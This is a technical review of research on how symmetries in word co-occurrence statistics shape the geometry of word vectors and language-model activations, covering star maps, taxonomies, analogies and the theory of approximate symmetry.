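Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026), in *Sky sphere representation in language models*, looked for a map of the sky in seven openly available models with 32 to 235 billion parameters. They used 188 objects, consisting of 85 bright stars, all 88 official constellations, and 15 galaxies, nebulae and star clusters. They inserted each name into 25 unfinished sentences about nearness, such as "in the night sky X appears near". They then reduced the activations to their main components and fitted a linear map from these to the objects' true positions, each time leaving out the object they wanted to predict.

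In six of the seven models, the fit explained much of the variation in position, up to 65–85% in the best layers. The median error in those layers was 12–21 degrees, not much more than the typical radius of a constellation (10–15 degrees). They also tested whether a flat star chart could explain the result, and found no sign in the top eight components of the seam such a chart has where 360 degrees meets 0.

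The map almost vanished from the top eight components when Berdnikov and Liokumovich used general sentences, such as ones about an object's discoverer or temperature. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the exception among the models, lacked this geometry but still placed more than 70% of the objects to within one degree when they asked it directly for coordinates.

Storan and colleagues reanalysed the activations for a version of Mistral Large 2. They measured the similarity between each pair of the 188 objects and grouped the pairs by the angle between them in the sky, in steps of ten degrees. The group averages explained 49% of the variation in similarity, compared with 0.2% after the names were shuffled. About half of the variation does not depend on the angle, and some of that is probably because the model separates stars from constellations.

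The main components came in the order the theorem predicts, with four mostly of degree 1, four of degree 2, and then degree 3. The theorem allows only three of degree 1, but the contrast between stars and constellations takes up much of the first component and spreads the degree-1 patterns over four. After Storan and colleagues chose the best three dimensions within those four, the mean cosine between the objects' positions there and their true positions was 0.92, compared with 0.12 for shuffled names. For degree 2, the figures were 0.73 and 0.17.

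They conclude that the models contain spherical harmonics rather than a sphere. This adds to the earlier finding more than it contradicts it, since the degree-1 harmonics form a sphere. Five of the seven models clearly show the expected order. The share of variation that depends on the angle ranges from 58% in the larger Qwen3 model to 7% in gpt-oss-120b.

### Four books out of 24

Storan and colleagues looked for the symmetry in 24 public-domain astronomy books. For each book, they measured the correlation between the entries of M* and the cosine of the angle between each pair of objects, and compared it with the correlations from 500 random assignments of the names to positions. Four books passed at the usual 5% level, with correlations from 0.22 to 0.45: two by Olcott from 1907 and 1912, one by Serviss from 1888 and one by Bonwick from 1866. Together, the four have about 131,000 words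 and mention 39 objects often enough for the test. Text8, the Wikipedia sample where the cycle of the months appeared, is 130 times as long, but its correlation was 0.01 (p = 0.48).

The word vectors from the four guides matched the true positions with a mean cosine of 0.55, compared with 0.22 for shuffled names. To test whether the guides scored below the model's 0.92 because they contain so little text, Storan and colleagues simulated books of the same size with exactly symmetric statistics. Most of the simulated scores fell between 0.27 and 0.56, so 0.55 is what we would expect from a good sample.

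However, the test that selected the books overlaps with the result. A table that follows the cosine of the angle is the kernel C(t) = t, which produces a sphere. Books chosen because their tables resemble that kernel are likely to have vectors that resemble a sphere, which may explain why the guides did better than about 93% of the simulated ones. The degree-2 patterns depend less on the selection, but the evidence for them is much weaker. The cosine was 0.39, while 95% of the shuffles scored below 0.35.

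The four passes are unlikely to be luck alone. Among 24 books with no relation to the sky, about one would pass at the 5% level by chance, and all four had p-values of 0.01 or less. Another book by Serviss, on observing with a telescope, failed with a correlation of 0.01. *Astronomy for Young Folks* also failed, with a correlation of −0.08. It moves through the sky month by month but keeps returning to the same famous objects. Not every book about stars shows the symmetry, which appears in those that lead the reader from each object to its neighbours across the whole sky.

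The symmetry therefore depends on the genre of the text. In general text, "Mimosa" is usually a plant or a drink and "Peacock" a bird, and when two real stars appear together, it is often because both are famous. The purpose of the mentions seems to matter more than their number, since one of the Olcott guides reached 0.45 with 361 mentions of the objects, fewer than the 792 in text8. The small number in text8 could still hide a weak signal. Similarly, the sphere in language models fades when the sentence is not about nearness. A test that averages over all kinds of text could therefore miss a symmetry that a model learns from one kind and uses in the right context.

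It is less certain that passages like those in the guides gave the models their map. Storan and colleagues estimate that 32 to 64 times as much of this text, roughly four to eight million words, would close the gap with the model, and its training set could plausibly contain that much. But most large training sets probably also contain star catalogues, and when Berdnikov and Liokumovich asked models for coordinates, the answers were far more accurate than the sphere would allow. A model could work out from coordinates which objects are close together. Berdnikov and Liokumovich think the map is unlikely to reflect memorized coordinates because their sentences mention none, but a model could still use coordinates when processing a sentence about nearness. Training one model without catalogues and another without star guides would separate the two explanations.

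## Do category trees and word pairs have symmetries of their own?

A regular category tree keeps its shape when two matching branches swap places, even though "kind of" cannot serve as a group operation. The words in pairs such as "king" and "queen" can also swap places. Both kinds of swap are group actions, so the statistics of text could be invariant under them.

### Four leaves and a square

Suppose that "plant" divides into "flower" and "moss" and "animal" divides into "bird" and "fish", and consider only the four words at the bottom. In an invented table, let each word have an entry of 1 in M* with itself, 0.5 with its sibling (the other word under the same parent) and 0.1 with each of its two cousins. The eigenvectors are easy to guess:

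| Pattern | Flower | Moss | Bird | Fish | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.7 |
| Plants against animals | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1.3 |
| Flower against moss | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Bird against fish | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.5 |

For the plants-against-animals pattern, for example, the row for "flower" gives 1 + 0.5 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 1.3.

The table stays the same if we exchange "flower" with "moss", "bird" with "fish", or the whole plant branch with the whole animal branch. We can make or omit each exchange, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 operations. They match the eight symmetries of a square if we place the words at its corners in the order flower, bird, moss, fish, so that siblings are diagonally opposite. Every rotation or reflection of the square keeps opposite corners opposite, so it keeps siblings together, and only eight rearrangements of the four words do that.

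The four seasons have this symmetry too, so the group alone does not determine whether four words form a ring or a tree. That depends on the entries of the kernel. Let a be the entry for a word with itself, b for neighbours on the square, and c for opposite corners. The two once-round waves have eigenvalue a − c, and the alternating pattern has eigenvalue a − 2b + c, which exceeds a − c by 2(c − b). If neighbours are more strongly associated than opposites, the once-round waves have the larger eigenvalue and we see a ring. If opposites are more strongly associated, the alternating pattern has the larger eigenvalue and splits the words into two pairs of siblings.

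The two shapes are stretched versions of each other. In three dimensions, the seasons form a square of radius 0.67 whose corners lie alternately 0.27 above and below its plane. In the tree example, the radius is 0.5 and the height is 0.57, so "flower" and "moss" are the ends of one line segment, "bird" and "fish" are the ends of another, and the two segments cross 1.14 apart. Between these cases, when b equals c, the words form a regular tetrahedron.

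Larger trees have far more symmetries than rings of the same size. A balanced binary tree with eight leaves has 128, while an octagon has 16. However, we can place the eight leaves round an octagon so that all 16 of its symmetries are among the tree's 128, with siblings opposite each other and cousins a quarter turn apart. An exactly regular tree of this kind would therefore have an invariance R squared of 1 under the shifts of an eight-place cycle. We could tell it from a ring only by looking at the kernel, where the association would be strongest between words on opposite sides of the circle.

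### From leaves to whole trees

Real taxonomies also have words at the upper levels. The swaps never move these words to the bottom, so the theorem for finite groups does not apply to the whole tree. Nava and Wyart prove a separate result for this case. They assume that M* is a positive, decreasing function of the number of steps between two words in WordNet. Swapping matching branches does not change any distance, so the statistics are invariant under all the swaps.

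Dependence on distance alone is a stronger assumption than invariance under the swaps. The table for a four-level binary tree of 15 words has 120 free entries. Invariance under the swaps reduces them to 20, and dependence on distance alone reduces them to seven. For example, the entry for "organism" and "animal" can differ from the entry for "bird" and "owl" if the table is only invariant under the swaps, but the two must be equal if entries depend only on distance, because both pairs are one step apart.

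Their first theorem divides the eigenvectors into two types. Some give every word on the same level the same value. The others contrast the two branches below one node and are zero everywhere else. They are zero outside those branches because any word there is equally far from matching words in each branch, so the contributions cancel. The proof uses only the fact that swaps preserve distances, so it would also work under the weaker condition of swap invariance.

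By the second theorem, when the association falls with distance, the leading contrast at the top of the tree has an eigenvalue at least as large as those of the leading contrasts one level down, and the same holds at each lower level. Principal components should therefore separate plants from animals before they separate birds from fish.

To see how large these effects are, we can use the curve that Nava and Wyart fitted to counts from English Wikipedia. They sampled 5,000 pairs of words at each distance from zero to six steps and found that the average entry is close to 1.967·e^(−1.235d) for words d steps apart. This gives 0.57 for a parent and child and 0.17 for two siblings, which correspond to appearing together about 1.8 and 1.2 times as often as chance predicts. Applied to the words "organism", "plant", "animal", "flower", "moss", "bird" and "fish", the curve gives these eigenvalues:

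| Pattern | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|
| All seven words on the same side | 3.47 |
| Plant branch against animal branch | 2.71 |
| Flower against moss; bird against fish | 1.80 (twice) |
| Organism against the four leaves | 1.73 |
| Plant, bird and fish against animal, flower and moss | 1.20 |
| Plant and animal against the other five | 1.06 |

The contrast between plants and animals is much stronger than the rest. The two finer contrasts are equally strong and only slightly stronger than the pattern that separates "organism" from the leaves, so small irregularities in the counts could mix all three.

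### Cutting regular trees out of WordNet

WordNet is far from a regular tree. Some entries have several parents, and the number of branches varies from node to node. Nava and Wyart show that the theory still holds exactly if nodes on the same level have the same number of children, whatever that number is. With three equal branches, for example, the contrasts at a node come in tied pairs. When sibling branches differ in size or shape, the contrasts no longer separate exactly, and they treat such trees as perturbed versions of regular ones.

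They therefore tested regular trees cut out of WordNet. They began with nouns that appear in both their Wikipedia counts and the vocabulary of Gemma 2B, an earlier model than the Gemma 2 2B that Karkada and colleagues used. This left 17,566 words, or 11,735 after they removed ambiguous cases. They gave each entry a single parent, chosen to make its path from the top as long as possible, and closed the gaps left by the missing words. They then sampled complete binary trees of 15 words, up to 5,000 trees for each top word. Only 21 words could head such a tree, and 144 could head one of seven words.

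For each sampled tree, they compared the leading k eigenvectors predicted by the fitted curve with the leading k measured from the word vectors. They scored the overlap between the spaces spanned by the two sets, which is 1 if the spaces coincide and averages k/15 for a random space. Comparing whole spaces avoids penalising tied eigenvectors for mixing. As controls, they shuffled the vectors across the whole vocabulary and within each tree.

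In Nava and Wyart's plots, the overlap is clearly above the shuffled controls for both word2vec-style vectors and Gemma's output vectors, which the model uses to score each possible next word. This holds for trees headed by "organism" and "cognition" and for the other eligible words. With seven-word trees, the overlap still exceeds the stricter control for most of the 144 words. In activations from the middle layers of Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the overlap is much weaker but still above the controls. Nava and Wyart gave the models only single words, such as "Animal", so the result might differ for words inside a sentence.

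It is less clear how much this result bears on symmetry. Nava and Wyart computed the word2vec-style vectors directly from M*, so that comparison tests the counts, not a trained model. An irregular tree would also beat a shuffled control, as long as words that are close in the taxonomy appear together more often. The fitted curve describes averages over thousands of pairs, and the plotted error bands show how precisely those averages are known, not how widely individual pairs scatter around them. Exchanging "bird" and "fish", however, involves individual entries. Nava and Wyart do not report how much of the variation among entries distance explains, which would be the counterpart of the 0.87 for the months.

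Their selection has one advantage over that of Storan and colleagues. They chose trees for their shape in WordNet, without checking whether the counts were regular, so the agreement does not come from picking words with symmetric statistics. But a sampled tree uses only two of a node's children, even when it has ten, so the test cannot detect differences in size between the full branches.

### The same geometry from what a direction should do

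Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, explain the geometry of hierarchies without using word counts. They start by requiring, for example, that adding the vector for "animal" to a model's final activation should make words for animals more probable, but should not make words for mammals more probable relative to words for birds. Otherwise, the vector would also contain information about the kind of animal.

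A word's score is the dot product of its output vector with this activation, so adding the "animal" vector must raise the scores of all animal words by the same amount. Park and colleagues deduce that the "animal" vector is perpendicular to the difference between the "bird" and "mammal" vectors, and to the difference between the "bird" and "animal" vectors. These angles depend on how the space is scaled, and Park and colleagues first rescale it so that the output vectors vary equally in every direction.

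This argument doesn't need matching branches, so it also applies to a lopsided taxonomy with one kind of reptile and a hundred kinds of bird. It requires every animal word to be equally an animal, meaning that "dog" and "otter" have the same dot product with the "animal" vector. Park and colleagues expect real models to satisfy this only approximately, with dot products scattered around a common value.

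They tested the idea on Gemma 2B with 593 groups of nouns and 364 groups of verbs from WordNet, each with at least 50 words in the model's vocabulary. They estimated each concept's vector from 70% of its words. The remaining words' dot products with that vector were near the predicted value, while those of random words were near zero. They also added a vector that points from "plant" to "animal". On average, this raised the log odds of an animal word over a plant word by 5.13 and changed the log odds of a reptile over a mammal by only −0.06. However, the second change had a standard deviation of 1.22, so the vector affected individual animal words differently, shifting the odds for a typical reptile-mammal pair by a factor of about three in one direction or the other.

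The right angles are harder to interpret. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that such angles "occur practically everywhere, even at places they should not". One of Park and colleagues' controls partly supports this objection. After they shuffled the output vectors among the words, the differences between child and parent concepts were still at right angles to the parent, because every word for a mammal is also a word for an animal and the two estimates share data. When they drew a separate 70% sample for each concept, the real vectors still gave right angles but the shuffled ones gave a cosine of about −0.2, so the angles reflect more than the overlap between the word lists.

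Nava and Wyart repeated this test on vectors built from their fitted curve alone, with no language model. The differences between child and parent were again nearly at right angles to the parent, with more scatter than in Gemma. Even without noise, the angles were not exactly 90 degrees. A model can therefore have this geometry without a special mechanism for hierarchy, although it may use the geometry once it exists. Park and colleagues do not try to explain why models acquire such vectors, so the two accounts are compatible. Only the account based on counts predicts larger eigenvalues for broad divisions than for fine ones.

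### Flipping an attribute

Word pairs have a simpler structure than trees. "King" and "queen" differ in gender, as "man" and "woman" do, and their vectors often satisfy king − man + woman ≈ queen, so the four words roughly form a parallelogram. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) explains this with a model in which every word is a list of two-valued attributes, such as royal or not royal and feminine or masculine. Flipping the gender attribute of every word exchanges "king" with "queen" and "man" with "woman".

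With two attributes, the flips form the four-element group Z_2 × Z_2, the same group as in the Kariera marriage rules. The group allows four patterns: a constant, a contrast by gender, a contrast by royalty, and the product of the two contrasts, which gives "king" and "woman" one sign and "queen" and "man" the other. A parallelogram requires king − man + woman − queen to equal zero, so the product pattern must be absent, because its four values add up with the same sign in that sum. Flip symmetry allows the product pattern, as the box-shaped arrangement in the Kariera example shows, so the symmetry alone does not produce a parallelogram.

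The product pattern disappears because the attributes are independent. In the model, the ratio of observed to chance co-occurrence for two words is a product of one factor per attribute, so its logarithm is a sum of one contribution per attribute. For any third word, the entry for "woman" minus the entry for "man" contains only the contribution of gender, and the entry for "queen" minus the entry for "king" is the same. A word's vector is a weighted sum of the entries in its row, so the two pairs of words also have the same vector difference.

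A numerical example shows how much the logarithm matters. Suppose each attribute multiplies the ratio by 1.5 when two words agree on it and by 0.5 when they differ. The ratio is then 2.25 for a word with itself, 0.75 for "king" with "queen" or with "man", and 0.25 for "king" with "woman".

| Table used | Eigenvalue for gender and for royalty | Eigenvalue for the product |
|---|---|---|
| The ratios themselves | 2.00 | 1.00 |
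| M* | 1.97 | 0.14 |
| Logarithms of the ratios | 2.20 | 0 |

The parallelogram is exact with the logarithms and nearly exact with M*. With the raw ratios, it appears only if the vectors have too few dimensions to include the product. Korchinski and colleagues found the same order on Wikipedia, where vectors based on the logarithm were more accurate than vectors based on the ratio. They used a standard test of 19,544 analogies and a vocabulary of 10,000 words.

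The two attributes in this example are equally strong, so the table has all eight symmetries of a square with corners in the order man, woman, queen, king. The product of the two attributes alternates in sign around that square. This alternating pattern had the largest eigenvalue of any non-constant pattern in the tree and a small one for the seasons. Here its eigenvalue is zero, so the words lie in a plane.

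Parallelograms also depend little on how often the paired words appear together. Korchinski and colleagues removed the entries for the pairs in an analogy family, such as "king" with "queen", from their Wikipedia table, and accuracy fell only slightly. Their model with eight attributes has 256 words, so removing the pairs that differ only in gender changes one entry in each row of 256. The other 255 still record which words are feminine. The months in the finite-group theorem are different, because the entries among the twelve names determine the shape by themselves. The entries among the four words of an analogy could be quite irregular without much effect on their vectors.

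### Default forms

In ordinary English, the two words in a pair are rarely used in equivalent ways. "Actress" refers only to women, while many writers use "actor" for anyone in the profession. A flip would have to give "actress" the statistics of "actor", including its use as a general term, so the flip cannot be an exact symmetry.

Whether this matters for the parallelogram depends on the kind of inequality. In Korchinski and colleagues' model, a parameter q compares how common the two values of an attribute are. When q is 1, they are equally common and the flip is an exact symmetry. If q is ½, meaning feminine words have half the total frequency of masculine ones, the gender factor might be 1.5 for two feminine words, 0.75 for a mixed pair and 1.125 for two masculine words. Exchanging feminine with masculine would swap 1.5 with 1.125, so the flip would change the statistics. The logarithms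 still add up, however, and the parallelogram remains exact. So the model does not require the flip to be a symmetry, although most of the simulations and the analysis of smaller vocabularies assume that it is. Korchinski and colleagues do not estimate q for real attributes.

A default form creates a different problem, because "actor" can be used for any gender, unlike "king". If half the mentions of "actor" have no particular gender, then, using the factors of 1.5 and 0.5 again, its gender factors are 1.25 with masculine words and 0.75 with feminine ones. The logarithms of these factors differ by 0.51, compared with 1.10 for "man". "Actress" and "woman" are equally feminine, so the gap in gender between "actress" and "actor" is only 73% of the gap between "woman" and "man". The four words no longer form a parallelogram because the inequality differs between the pairs.

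Korchinski and colleagues also describe a version of their model with a third, neutral value for each attribute. It suits words such as "table", which have no gender. For words with a weak neutral effect, the contrast between feminine and masculine keeps nearly the same eigenvalue as before. This version still gives each word one fixed value, so it doesn't easily fit a default form, which is neutral in some sentences and masculine in others. Words with several senses pose a similar problem, which Korchinski and colleagues list among the limitations of their model.

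## Is an approximate symmetry enough?

The theorems that predict shapes from symmetry assume that M* is exactly invariant, but no measured table is. They would be of little use for real text if a small irregularity in the counts could ruin the predicted shape. How much of that shape remains depends on the size of the irregularity and the gaps between the eigenvalues.

### From a square to a rhombus

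In the invented table for the seasons, each season has an entry of 1 with itself, 0.4 with its neighbours and 0.1 with its opposite. Suppose writers often contrast summer with winter, so that entry rises to 0.3 while the entry for spring with autumn stays at 0.1. A quarter turn now changes the table, because it swaps these two entries.

The pattern that separates spring from autumn keeps its eigenvalue of 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, but the eigenvalue of the pattern that separates summer from winter falls from 0.9 to 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. Seen from above, the square becomes a rhombus with half-diagonals of √(0.9/2) = 0.67 and √(0.7/2) = 0.59, and the seasons keep their order around it. The height of the alternating pattern grows from 0.27 to 0.32.

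The invariance R squared under quarter turns is 0.97 if we count the diagonal of the table and 0.73 if we don't. Raising each season's entry with itself from 1 to 2 would raise the first score to 0.995 without changing any of the directions along which the words vary. A reported score therefore means little unless we know whether it includes the diagonal. Storan and colleagues included the diagonal for chords but scored only pairs of different objects for stars in language models, so their 0.82 and 0.49 are not on the same scale.

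### Errors and gaps

We can write any measured table as a symmetric table S, obtained by averaging over the group, plus an error E. The size of the error, ‖E‖, is the largest factor by which E can multiply a vector's length. In the rhombus example, S has the entry 0.2 for both pairs of opposite seasons and a double eigenvalue of 0.8, and the error has size 0.1.

Hermann Weyl proved that no eigenvalue can move by more than ‖E‖. In the example, the eigenvalues move from 0.8 to 0.9 and 0.7, the full amount allowed. Weyl's theorem also gives a minimum size for the error. The eigenvalues of the once-a-year wave in text8 are 2.17 and 1.59. Exact symmetry would make them equal, so the error in the month table must be at least half their difference, or 0.29.

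A theorem by Chandler Davis and William Kahan limits how far the patterns themselves can turn. For a plane of patterns, such as the one that holds the yearly circle, the angle θ by which the plane tilts satisfies

sin θ ≤ ‖E‖ / δ,

where δ is the gap between the plane's eigenvalue in S and all the other eigenvalues in the measured table. An error of a given size does little damage if the gap is wide and can do a lot if the gap is narrow. In the rhombus example, the gap is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4, so the plane could tilt by up to 14 degrees, although in fact it doesn't tilt at all.

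The theorem limits how far the plane can tilt, but not how far directions within it can turn. Because the plane's two eigenvalues are equal, even a tiny error can determine where the long axis of the resulting ellipse points. For example, if the spring–summer entry rises to 0.6 and the winter–spring entry falls to 0.2, the double eigenvalue of 0.9 splits into 1.11 and 0.72. The long axis turns by about 45 degrees and now separates spring and summer from autumn and winter. The plane tilts by only about 15 degrees, below the limit of 23. So it is reasonable for Storan and colleagues to rotate each predicted plane to fit the data before comparing positions.

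For the real months, the limit is too loose to guarantee a circle. If the R squared of 0.87 in text8 refers to the whole table, averaging loses 13% of the variation. The squares of the four largest eigenvalues add up to 8.6, so that 13% amounts to at least 1.1. If all of it lay in a single pattern, the error's size would be about 1.06. The gap between the yearly circle and the next eigenvalue is only about 1.0, so the limit would allow any tilt. If the error were scattered like random noise, its size would be about 0.6 and the limit would be nearly 40 degrees. The measured tilt is smaller, about 22 degrees, since the less pure of the two yearly patterns has 86% of its squared length in the plane of the pure waves.

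Weaker patterns have smaller gaps and should be distorted more, and this happens with Bach's chords. The predicted irreps account for 96%, 87% and 66% of the three leading planes, compared with about 17% for a random plane. When Storan and colleagues varied the number of neighbouring chords they counted, the angles and these shares stayed largely the same, with some change in the third plane. The eigenvalues, and so the sizes of the circles, drifted more.

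### When the operations themselves are approximate

The calendar's shifts are exact even when the text is irregular, because twelve shifts always return every month name to its place. Shifts estimated from data may be only approximate. Suppose we fit a rotation that takes each month's vector to the next one and get 31 degrees instead of 30. Twelve such rotations come to 372 degrees, so the plane ends up 12 degrees past its starting position. Mathematicians call such an assignment of matrices to operations a near-representation, because the matrices combine almost, but not exactly, as the operations do.

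In 1982, David Kazhdan proved that, for a broad class of groups that includes every finite group, every near-representation by length-preserving matrices is close to an exact one. The distance depends on the largest error, not on the number of dimensions. In 2017, Timothy Gowers and Omid Hatami proved a related result for finite groups. It requires the errors to be small only on average, but the exact representation may have a slightly different number of dimensions. In our example, the exact representation is the rotation by 30 degrees.

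These theorems don't guarantee that the nearby representation is interesting. A rotation of one degree per month also misses its starting point by 12 degrees after a year, but the nearest exact representation leaves everything fixed. A model whose months barely differ would therefore pass this test without arranging them in a circle.

The theorems also don't help show that text is symmetric, because they concern matrices that represent operations, while M* is a table that the operations may or may not leave unchanged. Averaging a table over the group already gives an exactly invariant version, which differs from the original by no more than the largest change any single operation causes.

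### Removing the months from their own table

The perturbation theorems assume that the months' vectors depend only on the twelve-by-twelve table, but a word's vector also reflects its associations with thousands of other words. Karkada and colleagues tested how much this matters by erasing the months' associations with one another. In the table for English Wikipedia, they set the joint frequency of every pair of months to the value expected by chance, which makes all 144 entries for those pairs zero. They then computed 1,000-dimensional vectors for the 25,000 words.

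The circle reappeared, with the months in calendar order. The dot products between the new vectors also closely matched the erased entries. Karkada and colleagues again left "May" out of the principal components.

The calendar order in the vectors must therefore come from other words. "Ski" appears more often with "December" than with "August", and "beach" does the reverse. Many words vary with the season in this way, and together they determine each month's place in the year.

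A simplified calculation shows how few such words are needed. Suppose n words, including the twelve months, are spread evenly over the year, and the entry for each pair follows a single yearly cosine. The eigenvalue of the yearly wave is then proportional to n, while the error from erasing the months' block is proportional to 12. The ratio of error to gap is 12/n, so the damage shrinks as the number of seasonal words grows. Keeping only the two leading dimensions gives these results:

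| Seasonal words other than the months | Radius of the months' circle, compared with the intact table |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 10 | 64% |
| 100 | 91% |
| 1,000 | 99% |

Erasing the block also creates a new pair of patterns with negative eigenvalues, which represent the hole in the table. A model with enough dimensions to reproduce the table exactly would have to include them, and the products of its word vectors and neighbour vectors would be zero for every pair of months. In a large vocabulary, these patterns are weaker than many others, so a model with 1,000 dimensions leaves them out. The recovery therefore depends on the model having too few dimensions to reproduce the table exactly.

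Karkada and colleagues also repeated the experiment with only the months and ten seasonal words, with the months' own block still set to zero, and the circle reappeared. The number words "one" to "seventeen", which are not seasonal, did not restore the order of the months. With the 100 most seasonal words, the match was very good, and the error fell roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of words. Randomly chosen words also reduced the error, but more slowly.

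These small experiments are weaker evidence than the first one. Karkada and colleagues chose the words whose affinity with the month vectors most strongly follows a yearly wave, so we should expect these words to restore the wave. The experiment on the whole vocabulary involved no such selection. It shows that the circle does not need the months' direct associations, though those associations may still contribute when they are present.

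### A hidden time of year

To explain the recovery, Karkada and colleagues propose a model with a latent variable, an unobserved quantity that affects many words at once. Here it is the time of year t that a passage is about. Each word i has a season t_i in which it is most common, and its frequency at time t is

P(i | t) = P(i)·(1 + g(t − t_i)),

where g is a bump that peaks at zero, falls off on both sides and averages zero over the year. If words occur independently once the time of year is fixed, the joint frequency of two words is

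P(i, j) = P(i)·P(j)·(1 + K(t_i − t_j)),

where K(Δ) is the average over the year of g(u)·g(u + Δ). Their association depends only on the time between their seasons.

For example, let g be a cosine of amplitude 0.8, so that a winter word is 1.8 times as common as usual at its peak and 0.2 times as common as usual six months later. Compared with chance, two words that peak at the same time then appear together 1 + 0.8²/2 = 1.32 times as often, words that peak six months apart 0.68 times as often, and words that peak three months apart equally often.

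If the seasons of all the words are evenly spaced, the table is circulant and its patterns are waves. Its eigenvalues and the gaps between them grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words, while the change made by erasing the 144 entries stays the same size. The theorems of Weyl and of Davis and Kahan then imply that the erasure doesn't affect the leading patterns in the limit of a large vocabulary.

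Real words also differ in ways unrelated to the season, so Karkada and colleagues extend the model by giving each word several two-valued attributes, such as royal or not royal, as well as a season. When season and attributes affect co-occurrence independently, the table splits into separate seasonal and attribute patterns. The months' circle and the parallelograms of word pairs can then both appear.

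### Is the group idle?

The latent-variable model is an objection to the group account. If a smooth hidden variable that affects many words is enough to produce the circle, the group may add only a more elaborate description. Karkada and colleagues note that the symmetry follows from how this model is constructed, so it doesn't need to be assumed separately.

However, the symmetry follows from the model's other assumptions. Every word has the same bump g, shifted to a different season, and every time of year gets the same amount of text. Together, these assumptions make the model invariant under shifts, since no time of year is special. The group now acts on the hidden time of year instead of on the twelve names. The latent variable explains why text might be nearly symmetric, and the symmetry explains why the resulting curve is a circle and not some other closed loop.

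The difference appears when the amount of text varies over the year. Suppose the amount rises by a share b above the average at two opposite times of the year and falls by the same share halfway between them. If g is a cosine, the two yearly eigenvalues then have a ratio of approximately (1 + b/2)/(1 − b/2), and the circle becomes an ellipse. A share of 31% would be enough to produce the unequal eigenvalues of the months in text8. Sampling noise could also produce them, and the present measurements do not distinguish between the two causes.

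The two accounts therefore make different predictions when the hidden variable is smooth but not symmetric:

| Feature | Exact invariance under a group | A smooth hidden variable alone | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalues | Tied in pairs | No ties required | Near-ties for months and chords |
| Steps between neighbours | Equal | In order, but of any size | Nearly equal for months, doubtful for colour names |
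| Unevenly placed words | No prediction from the finite-group theorem | Slow variation comes first | Slow variation for American states |
| Operations whose order matters | Circles with related sizes and positions | No specific prediction | Related circles for chords |

The American states are the clearest case where no group acts on the words. They are unevenly spaced, and no rearrangement that takes Texas to Ohio preserves the distances between them. Karkada and colleagues built a theoretical table for the 48 contiguous states in which the association between states falls exponentially with distance. They computed its patterns numerically because the formula for evenly spaced words does not apply. The strongest patterns vary slowly across the map, as waves would, and similar patterns appear in simple word vectors, a text-embedding model and Gemma 2 2B. They chose the parameters and compared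 the maps by eye, so this is evidence for a general tendency and not a precise test. They also left out Gemma's strongest pattern, which separated two-token names, such as "New York", from the rest.

A group can still be relevant to unevenly placed words if it acts on the space they lie in. For example, stars are unevenly placed, but rotations act on the whole sphere. Without a correction, a cluster of names would count more than an isolated star, so Storan and colleagues gave each object a weight that falls as the density of objects around it rises. They measured density with a bell curve about 20 degrees wide.

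Chords are the best evidence that the group helps explain the data, because the order of the operations on them matters. A hidden variable explains part of the result. If the variable is the key of a passage, each chord has a fixed role relative to the key, and all twelve keys are equally common, then the table is invariant under transposition. But inversion symmetry requires the circles of major and minor chords to have the same radius, which the hidden variable does not, and adding this symmetry hardly lowers the R squared.

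For the chords, depending only on distance is also a stricter condition than invariance. A table for the months is invariant under shifts if and only if it depends only on distance around the year. For a group in which order matters, Storan and colleagues argue that the natural counterpart is a distance that doesn't change when the same operation is applied to both chords, either before or after the operations that label them. Such a distance would make C major as close to E flat minor, with which it shares no notes, as to A minor, with which it shares two. It captures only about half as much of the variation as invariance alone.

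### Exact symmetry without a circle

Prieto and colleagues give a third account, in which the shape of the vectors depends on how a network fits features into too few dimensions. In one experiment, they created data with twelve features whose correlations form a perfect cycle and trained small networks to compress and restore them. A purely linear network learned the main waves of the cycle. A network that replaced negative outputs with zero did the same with fewer than six dimensions. With six to ten dimensions, it placed the features in opposite pairs instead, because replacing negative outputs with zero could remove the negative interference within each pair.

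This second arrangement preserves the symmetry if each pair consists of features six places apart, because it then looks the same after every shift. But all the waves that complete an odd number of cycles are equally strong, so no single circle stands out. The group determines neither the kernel nor which of these arrangements a network learns.

Prieto and colleagues explain the choice by the size of the weights each method needs. Storing each feature on its own and filtering out interference requires weights with a total squared length of about one per feature. Using the correlations requires only about one per dimension, which is far less when the network has many more features than dimensions. Circles are therefore more likely under tight compression or weight decay, a common training method that penalises large weights. The months in the autoencoder trained on WikiText fit this explanation.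 A linear formula could recover them from the compressed numbers with an R squared of 0.98, so they did not depend on the filtering step.

This account and the group account explain different things. The experiment assumes cyclic correlations, and the network's constraints determine whether the network uses them. If it does, the symmetry explains why the main components are waves.

### Any table can be averaged over any group

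A more sceptical objection is that the group account cannot fail. We can take any twelve words in any order, average their table over Z_12, and obtain an exactly invariant table whose patterns are waves. The prediction then follows by algebra, whatever the words mean. Data can contradict only the claim that the averaging loses little.

Averaging over classes should lose much of the variation when there is no symmetry. If N pairs have unrelated random values and fall into k classes, the class averages capture about (k − 1)/(N − 1) of the variation. Twelve words on a cycle have 66 pairs in six classes, so the share is about 8%. It is 10% for seven words and 20% for four.

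These baselines apply only if we choose the order of the words in advance. A researcher who tried every order and reported the best would score well above them on pure noise. By a rough calculation that treats the entries as independent and normally distributed, the best of the 120 distinguishable orders of seven words would typically score about 0.4, and the best of the ten million orders of twelve words about 0.5. Calendar order and musical transposition were known long before anyone computed these tables, so the published scores for months and chords do not come from such a search.

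The three controls that Storan and colleagues applied to the chords make this claim testable. Shuffling the labels keeps every number in the table and breaks only the link between words and group operations. Comparing rival symmetries shows whether the choice of action matters, and using unseen chorales tests whether the group describes music that was not included in the average.

The tests can also fail. In text8, the names of stars showed no relation to the stars' positions in the sky, although averaging their table by angle would still have produced spherical harmonics.

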